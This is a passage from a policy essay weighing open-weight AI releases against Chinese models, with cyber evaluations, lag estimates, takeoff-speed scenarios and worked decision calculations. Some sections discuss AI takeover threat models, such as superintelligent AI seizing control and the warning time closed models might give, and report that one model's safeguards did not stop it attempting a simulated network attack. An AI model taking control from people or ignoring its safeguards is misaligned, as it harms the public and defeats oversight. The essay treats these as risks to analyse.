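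Biology is a harder case for the signatories. Amodei worries that capable models could help people create pandemic-level viruses quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. Giving the same model to more defenders might speed up research, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A shortage of chips wouldn't protect much either, because a small group would need only a few copies of the model.

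Nobody knows how large the biological danger is. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts' biological knowledge. That knowledge could also help scientists develop treatments, and answering questions well doesn't prove that a model could guide an unskilled person through laboratory work. But a single serious mistake could affect the whole world, and the developer couldn't withdraw the model after release. Biology is therefore the strongest reason to test a model before publishing its weights.

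### What Chinese military researchers gained from Llama

In 2024 the American government's NTIA warned that rival states could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". The best-documented example is from June 2024, when six Chinese researchers described a military model called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers had built ChatBIT on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

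The researchers built ChatBIT by adapting Llama with 100,000 records of military dialogue to help process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They reported that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether the military had put it into service. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* reports that ChatBIT apparently succeeded in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support.

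Adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the researchers could have achieved with so little data, when most models learn from trillions of tokens. Her comparison understates what Llama gave them, because Meta had already trained it on a vast amount of text. The researchers may not have achieved much, but the small dataset isn't enough to show that.

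Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC, who had used Llama to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. Another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Meta's licence prohibited military uses and espionage, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce those terms because it had published the model.

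These papers are good evidence that the researchers gained a free base model and experience in adapting it. They don't show that Llama improved a weapon or that any Chinese unit came to depend on the model. The PLA also soon had domestic models to use. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and was probably using them for intelligence. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found references to DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year, and to Qwen in one.

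## How much does an American release add when Chinese weights are already public?

Once the PLA could download DeepSeek's models, withholding a similar American model from it would have achieved little. An American model weaker than the best public one adds little to the capability already available, even if millions of people use it. A stronger one advances the open frontier (the best capability available in published weights) for everyone, including Chinese laboratories.

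In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing the risk a release adds, which they call marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. For example, if the worry is that criminals will use a new model to break into hospital computers, an assessor first describes that threat exactly, then asks what the criminals could do without open models and how well existing defences would stop them. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much more the new weights would allow, asks how hard it would be to defend against the extra danger, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research on cyberattacks and bioweapons to say how large the marginal risk was.

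For an American release, the most relevant comparison is now with Chinese weights. On any one skill, s, the capability a release adds is:

added(s) = max(0, m(s) − b(s))

m(s) is the new model's score and b(s) is the best score among public models. If the best public model scores 50 on a hacking test, an American model that scores 45 adds nothing there. One that scores 60 adds 10 points, even if it is worse at everything else. By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark Open added nothing on a programming test where Kimi K3 already scored higher, but it did add something in using software tools.

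### How many months open models trail

Researchers often express the distance between open and closed models in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out a simple way to calculate it:

lag = D − T(S)

An open model's lag is how long before its release a closed model first matched or beat its score. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on a general index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach that score.

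The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months, or about 7 points. The change is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, because individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

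The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. UK AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack without help. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

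CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, made similar comparisons in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a cyber measurement from October 2026.

| Evaluator | Open models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
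| Epoch AI | Leading models in 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models in 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |
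| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

UK AISI's range was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the cyber gap seems to have narrowed. But the institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch's later figure suggests they hadn't by August. GLM-5.3, released that month, was at about the level closed frontier models had reached in February.

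The gap between two models can be much wider in a particular skill than in their general scores. A general score is an average, so a model can do well overall while lacking one ability that an attacker needs. Many public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 on a public test of graduate-level science questions. CAISI also has a private test of translating programs between programming languages, which developers can't tune a model to because they haven't seen the questions. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 42, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

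*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap look too wide. This problem doesn't apply to CAISI's GLM-5.2 results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

A model's lag in general ability can also overstate its lag in a particular skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability. Anyone deciding on a release therefore needs a separate comparison for each dangerous skill. The table gives no lag for biology, where a mistake could do the most harm.

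### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and within days stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let Moonshot benefit from computing capacity other companies had already built. In Moonshot's own tests, the 2.8-trillion-weight model generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and did especially well at web searches and business tasks. It trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol.

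Government evaluators found Kimi K3 much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

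Kimi K3 was still capable of doing harm. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

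A month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 advanced the open frontier again. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It tested the model with chosen security partners during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, then published the weights under a permissive licence. Anthropic had given defenders a similar but longer head start with Mythos.

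By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the exploit test, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at about 41% on the same test. If these scores are comparable, publishing GPT-5.5's weights at the end of August, only four months after the model came out, would have added nothing on this test. Publishing Mythos 5's would have added 24 points. The scores may not be fully comparable, because Z.ai and CAISI set up their tests separately.

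A release can also add something by making an existing skill cheaper to use. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on hardware too small for Kimi K3, which might have put some skills within reach of more people. But GLM-5.3, which anyone could download six weeks earlier, has only 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as Meta's model. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An American model with the same abilities would add little to that danger.

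### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made this comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it considered whether an attacker could alter the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

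In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI altered gpt-oss to represent the worst that a skilled attacker with a budget of several million dollars might achieve. They compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the "High" threshold, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. It was generally the best of the open models, often by very little, but it was clearly ahead on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

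gpt-oss was already behind in general ability when it was released, with 140.8 points on Epoch AI's index against 145.8 for a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. Someone looking only at a general index would have concluded that gpt-oss added nothing, but it did add a little on the biology tests.

OpenAI's researchers altered their own model but tested the Chinese ones largely as released, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to publish. The study left out self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area. A developer would need better evidence to make the same assumption about a much stronger model.

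A test of marginal contribution has a further weakness when many companies use it. Suppose ten laboratories in turn each publish a model 3 points better at a dangerous skill than the best one available. Each can truthfully say it added little, but the best public model is now 30 points better. Used alone, the test could allow almost any capability to become public through a series of small steps. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also checking whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed threshold.

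### Does Chinese progress depend on American models?

If an American laboratory released the weights of its best model today, the public would get that level of capability earlier by roughly the time that Chinese open models lag behind. The same lag would mean a larger gap in capability if progress sped up. This estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories would have reached that level anyway and released their weights. They might take longer if they rely on distilling closed American models and lose access to those models' outputs.

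Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation, and of using Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. Moonshot denied the distillation charge, and several researchers doubted that it was technically plausible. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

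The dates give some reason to doubt the charge about Fable. Anthropic offered the model to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of ordinary access before it unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is very little time to collect answers, train such a large model on them and test it. A final round of training on a smaller set of answers would be quicker, so the dates don't rule out distillation.

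Kimi K3's uneven results offer some support for the accusation. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. A model trained on Claude's answers might therefore become good at general work and programming without learning to write exploits. But the results could look the same if Kimi K3's developer had not focused on hacking. GLM-5.3's much higher exploit score also suggests that a Chinese lab can develop this skill without copying it from the public version of Claude.

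Chinese laboratories get close to the frontier with surprisingly little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher and came out almost six months earlier. Distillation could explain part of the difference in computation, but so could better training methods, including ones that other laboratories have published.

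Withholding American weights would slow Chinese laboratories by an unknown amount. If an American release were more capable than the best existing open-weight models, Chinese laboratories could use it directly and later use its outputs to train new models. A weaker release would help them much less, because they already have better models to learn from.

### What American limits on Chinese models would change

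The accusations have strengthened calls to restrict Chinese models in the United States. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying privately for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed the letter defending open models and Amodei publicly opposed a ban.

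A US ban on Chinese models would affect the value of an American release more than its danger. American companies that could no longer use Qwen would have more need for a domestic replacement. Criminals abroad would still have every Chinese model that was already public, so an equally capable American model would give them nothing new. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted by Semafor, argues that data security depends more on who owns and operates the server than on who made the model.

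Sanctions on Chinese laboratories could have a larger effect if they changed what those laboratories publish. In July the United States threatened such sanctions, and Beijing vowed to retaliate.

### Will Beijing keep allowing releases?

China's government had sent mixed signals that month. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials' reasons included national security and concern about American models such as Mythos. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing at a conference in Shanghai. Webster notes that Xi also asked in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Homeland Security Newswire adds that the planning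 ministry had tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, while a standards body was drafting rules for open releases.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists three thresholds for models: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the rules would apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but the small Qwen models that make up most downloads are far below it.

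China's draft export rules would let officials stop a company from publishing a particular model, but they would not end releases altogether. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and paid services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the government promised easier procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences.

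One part of the draft rules took effect immediately, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for this list. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies before making them. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television that ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but wasn't doing so.

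Chinese companies were already becoming more cautious by mid-November. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models. The draft ban would cover exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, so companies had a legal reason for caution as well as a safety one. Open models could therefore keep improving at ordinary work but not at hacking, at least in the versions that companies publish.

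An American laboratory can't assume that the next Chinese model will make the laboratory's own release harmless. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing weights, the models already public would remain available, but no better Chinese ones would follow. Each later American release that surpassed them would then add the full difference in capability. This weakens the case for American open models as insurance against a Chinese shutdown, because the replacements would be most useful to businesses when they also added most to what attackers could download.

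The Chinese state would gain less from such a release than those attackers would, because it could still use the models that Chinese laboratories had stopped publishing. A small criminal group would have only the public ones.

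## How do slow and fast takeoff change the balance?

The danger from small groups of attackers depends partly on how quickly public models improve and how long defenders have to prepare. Takeoff speed also affects how much an American release would achieve, because many benefits of adoption take years to arrive.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, think most arguments about AI strategy rest on unstated forecasts of this kind. Their January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes eight possible futures so that policymakers can test a policy against each one.

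### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The eight worlds come from three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning it far outpaces people and improves itself, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning powerful but uneven and unable to pass certain limits for some time. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough easily or catching up is slow and expensive. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or mainly adapts and spreads what others have built.

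| World | AI progress | Catching up | China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Protect weights from theft; consider a crash national programme |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect weights; give allies secure access |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Stay at the frontier and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
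| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to block rivals or build defences; spread safe systems abroad |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Get capable, cheap systems into wide use early; still protect weights |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | Give partners access but keep critical elements at home |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Publish or widely license safe versions of key systems |
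| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

Sullivan and Feldman write little about open models directly. They say Washington must decide whether to rely on tightly controlled models or promote open ones to shape adoption abroad, but they don't make that choice for every world. They suggest publishing only in World Seven, where rivals would quickly copy any secret. Even there they want "safe versions" that run on American or allied platforms, a condition that could be set in a licence for hosted models but not imposed on a public download. In World Eight they simply expect open models to dominate.

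Promoting American open models therefore fits Worlds Seven and Eight best. It partly fits World Five, where cheap models behind the frontier could win a large share of the market, but publishing the best American model would give China something it couldn't easily build. In World Six, the United States has a comfortable lead and less reason to publish its models.

The case for promoting open weights is much weaker if superintelligence is possible. In Worlds One and Two, publishing the strongest weights would give rivals what Sullivan and Feldman most want to protect. In Worlds Three and Four, secrecy would last only a short time, but the country would badly need that time to protect its networks, hospitals and armed forces. In any of these worlds, an American laboratory could still publish a weaker model without adding much to what was already available, if Chinese laboratories had already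 published better ones.

A release can also change which world the United States is in. Sullivan and Feldman include stolen or released weights among the things that make catching up easy. An American company that published a frontier model in World One would push the country towards World Three.

For now, catching up looks fairly easy, since Chinese open models trail closed ones by months. That might not last if AI took over most AI research. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that the leader's advantage could then only grow, because the best AI would also produce the fastest improvements. This claim is probably too strong, since it makes little allowance for theft, distillation or a leader that publishes its weights. Segal is more cautious in *The AI Balance of Power*, arguing that the gap could widen if AI can rapidly improve itself and model development still needs huge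 amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

The eight worlds also leave out the speed of AI progress, so its effect needs a separate calculation. Superintelligence could arrive in a slow takeoff over 15 years, or progress could be very fast for a year and then reach a limit.

### What a four-month lag means at different speeds

On Epoch AI's general index, open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. One way to measure what that lag means at different speeds is by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the gap between the frontier and a model behind it is:

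gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A gap of 2 means that the frontier model can complete tasks twice as long.

| Doubling time | Gap behind a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 89 days | About 2.6 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

METR estimated seven months for 2019 to 2025 and, in January 2026, 89 days for the period since 2024. The one-month figure is an invented example of a fast takeoff.

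Suppose the best closed model can complete 32-hour tasks. An open model four months behind could complete tasks of about 22 hours if task length doubled every seven months, but only 2 hours if it doubled every month. In the fast case, publishing a four-month-old model would give away much less of the leader's advantage. A government that worried only about losing the race to China would have little reason to block it.

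But attackers don't need to match the frontier. Suppose one kind of cyberattack requires a model that can complete 10-hour tasks, and the best open model can complete 2-hour ones. Open models would become good enough for the attack in about 16 months with a seven-month doubling time, or about ten weeks with a one-month doubling time. At the faster pace, a safety test that found today's open model harmless would soon provide very little evidence about the next one.

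Defenders also need calendar time. A hospital group might need six months to replace vulnerable equipment, because its staff have to order and test the machines while keeping the wards running. In that time, the tasks that open models can complete would become 1.8 times as long in the slow case and 64 times as long in the fast one. Better AI could help the hospital find its weak points, but it wouldn't speed up every delivery or building permit.

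The formula assumes a constant lag. If automated research helped the leading laboratory extend the lag to eight months, the gap at a one-month doubling time would be 256 instead of 16. The lag could also shrink if Chinese laboratories automated their own research or learned to copy new models faster. A model that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so these numbers don't measure harm.

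### A worked example: publish now, wait or never publish

The decision depends on how likely a fast takeoff is and how much damage a release would do in one. An invented example can show how the two combine. Suppose that publishing a strong American model would gain the United States 10 points if takeoff is slow and lose it 40 if takeoff is fast, while never publishing scores zero in both cases. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected score from publishing is:

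10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This is above zero as long as a fast takeoff is less than 20% likely.

The government could also wait a year. Suppose it is clear by then which kind of takeoff is happening. If it is slow, the developer publishes and the country gains 7 points, 3 fewer than if it had published now. If it is fast, the developer keeps the weights and the score is zero. The expected score from waiting is 7(1 − p), which beats publishing now when p is above 3/43, or about 7%. Waiting also beats never publishing unless a fast takeoff is certain.

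At a probability of 10%, for example, publishing now scores 5 and waiting scores 6.3. Publishing now is worthwhile, but waiting is better because it avoids the whole loss while giving up a small part of the gain.

The loss of 40 should include only the harm that the American release adds. If Chinese weights that are already public would cause nine-tenths of that loss anyway, the release adds a loss of only 4, and both thresholds rise substantially.

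| Loss the release adds in a fast takeoff | Publishing now beats never publishing if a fast takeoff is | Waiting a year beats publishing now if a fast takeoff is |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | less than 20% likely | more than about 7% likely |
| 4 | less than about 71% likely | more than about 43% likely |

If G is the gain, L the added loss and c the value lost by waiting, publishing beats never publishing when p is below G/(G + L). Waiting beats publishing now when p is above c/(c + L). G isn't in the second formula because the country gets most of the gain even if it waits. Someone who thinks American adoption is worth twice as much should be more willing to publish eventually, but has no extra reason to publish now unless waiting also loses more value.

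The added loss is the most important assumption here because its plausible range is so wide. Doubling the gain raises the first threshold from 20% to 33%, and doubling the harm from delay raises the second from about 7% to 13%. Cutting the added loss by nine-tenths raises the two thresholds to 71% and 43%. If Beijing stopped new releases, however, the added loss from a later American model would be larger.

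The example also assumes that waiting a year would reveal the right answer with certainty and in time to act on it. If the evidence pointed to the right answer only four times in five, waiting would beat publishing now only above about 12%, and never publishing would be best above about 41%. A very fast takeoff might be over within the year.

The example's other simplifications probably matter less. It puts lost sales, political influence and possible deaths on one scale, and people with different values would weigh them differently. It considers only two takeoff speeds. It also assumes the model would be as valuable and dangerous a year later, when Chinese open models would probably have overtaken it. Both the gain and the added loss would then be smaller, so a developer that waited would in practice have to decide whether to release a newer model. Delay may do only modest harm, since developers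 who build on open models switch between them readily.

### Would adoption still matter in a fast takeoff?

The invented loss of 40 implies that the usual benefits of adoption count for little in a fast takeoff. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, gives a reason to think so. In it, AI that does AI research goes from human level to superintelligence in about a year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that open models were a year or two behind the leading companies' models in 2025. If the move from human level to superintelligence takes no longer than that, the leading companies will have passed human level while the public still has models only somewhat better than those of 2025.

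In that case, it would hardly matter whether developers in Jakarta preferred Llama or Qwen, because years of adoption would be a small advantage compared with a system that did most of its developer's research.

The lag is now much shorter than Alexander assumed. With a four-month lag and a one-year takeoff, the best open model at the end would be about as good as the leading closed model was after eight months. This assumes that open developers keep publishing throughout the takeoff. Alexander doubts they would, because he thinks governments would press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop once their models became good at hacking.

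Open models may lose their influence on the race and still be able to do great harm. Andrew Dickson made this objection to AI 2027 in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the scenario, a closed system in February 2028 can plan how to make a mirror-life organism, which is built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and could destroy the biosphere. Dickson points out that if open models lag by one year, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029. He asks how a model that was terrifying in one laboratory could be unimportant when everyone has it a year later.

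Kokotajlo replied that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "means irrelevance". He expects that by 2029, superintelligent systems with access to intelligence data would discover most groups that tried to build such a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if one succeeded, though he stressed that he wasn't confident about this. His answer also depends on someone building safe superintelligence, controlling it well and using it for surveillance on an enormous scale. If any of these conditions failed, the lagging open model would still be dangerous.

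Dickson adds that a slowdown could make open models riskier, because people would live longer with public models that can help make weapons before more advanced AI arrived to protect them. This complicates the example's assumption that publishing is a clear gain in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo thought the danger depended on how many groups want to build a deadly virus and lack only the know-how, and said evidence of ten such groups would make him much more concerned. A slow takeoff would give those groups longer to use any given model, but also give governments longer to develop vaccines, monitoring and rules.

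### Would open weights prevent concentrated power?

Some people think a fast takeoff makes open weights more important, because the greatest danger would be one company or government having far better AI than anyone else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) warns that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. Segal notes that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Washington's suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that governments could do the same.

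A downloaded model protects its users from being cut off, but how much this helps depends on the gap between open and closed models. In the slow case above, a country that lost access to closed models could fall back on an open one that completes tasks about two-thirds as long, and carry on with most of its work. In the fast case, its open model would be behind by a factor of 16, and the country would have little bargaining power against whoever controlled the frontier.

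In a fast takeoff, open weights would limit a leader's power only if someone kept publishing models at or very near the frontier. Those releases would also help attackers the most. They might not spread power very evenly either, because the organisations with the most chips could run the most copies. Open weights therefore seem to protect independence best in a slow takeoff, when the leader's advantage is smaller.

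That is still a substantial benefit. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* lists extreme concentration of power among the risks even if AI never becomes able to automate AI research. If companies had automated much ordinary work with AI, people who could run a good model themselves would depend less on the few companies that sold access.

### Alexander's case for letting governments react

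Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, after the industry's open letter, in his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He worries a great deal about superintelligent AI taking control from people, yet he is neutral about open weights. He likes the idea that people could own their AI as "free yeomen" instead of depending on companies as "corporate serfs". He also suspects that open weights won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would rather let that become clear on its own than spend political effort on a ban now.

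The lag, which he expects to stay at about six months, is central to his argument about AI takeover. If companies learn to control closed models but open ones remain dangerous, the closed models will provide six months of warning and time to prepare. After that, he expects defenders to keep the advantage because they will have better AI.

On misuse, he argues that governments are much more willing to react to a disaster than to prepare for one. If criminals use open models for hacking, they may cause billions of dollars of damage, and politicians will then restrict the models long before hackers could bring down the internet. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attempts fail, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that killed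 two people would bring a crackdown before anyone could kill thousands.

In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan agreed that Congress tends to act in complex areas only after "real world impacts". But he considered this a problem, because it leaves the government trying to catch up.

Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the small improvement in effectiveness and the enormous one. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If the effectiveness of attacks grew at the same rate as the length of tasks AI can complete, that would take a little over five years at a seven-month doubling time and nine months at a one-month doubling time. If someone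 attempted an attack once a year on average, at random, the chance of no warning attack in that period would be less than 1% in the slow case and about 47% in the fast one.

Alexander answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. This second point is plausible, since models have already become good at hacking. But a government might respond by regulating hacking and leaving biology for later.

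A new law could stop American companies from publishing more models but couldn't recall those already public, so early harm is a useful warning only if the public models can't do much worse. That may well be true in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one, developers might publish several much stronger models between the first attack and the new law.

The American strategy could also shorten the warning time that Alexander relies on. To win demanding developers from Chinese laboratories, American companies would have to publish models close to the frontier. If they cut the lag from six months to two, defenders would lose four of their six months to prepare. His argument therefore supports tolerating open models that trail the frontier more than it supports subsidising ones that catch up.

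### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

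This supersedes Anthropic's earlier finding that it had seen no sustained doubling of its research pace. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In informal polls, employees reported being up to 12 times as productive with the latest model, but METR gave those polls very little weight.

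Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the company had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

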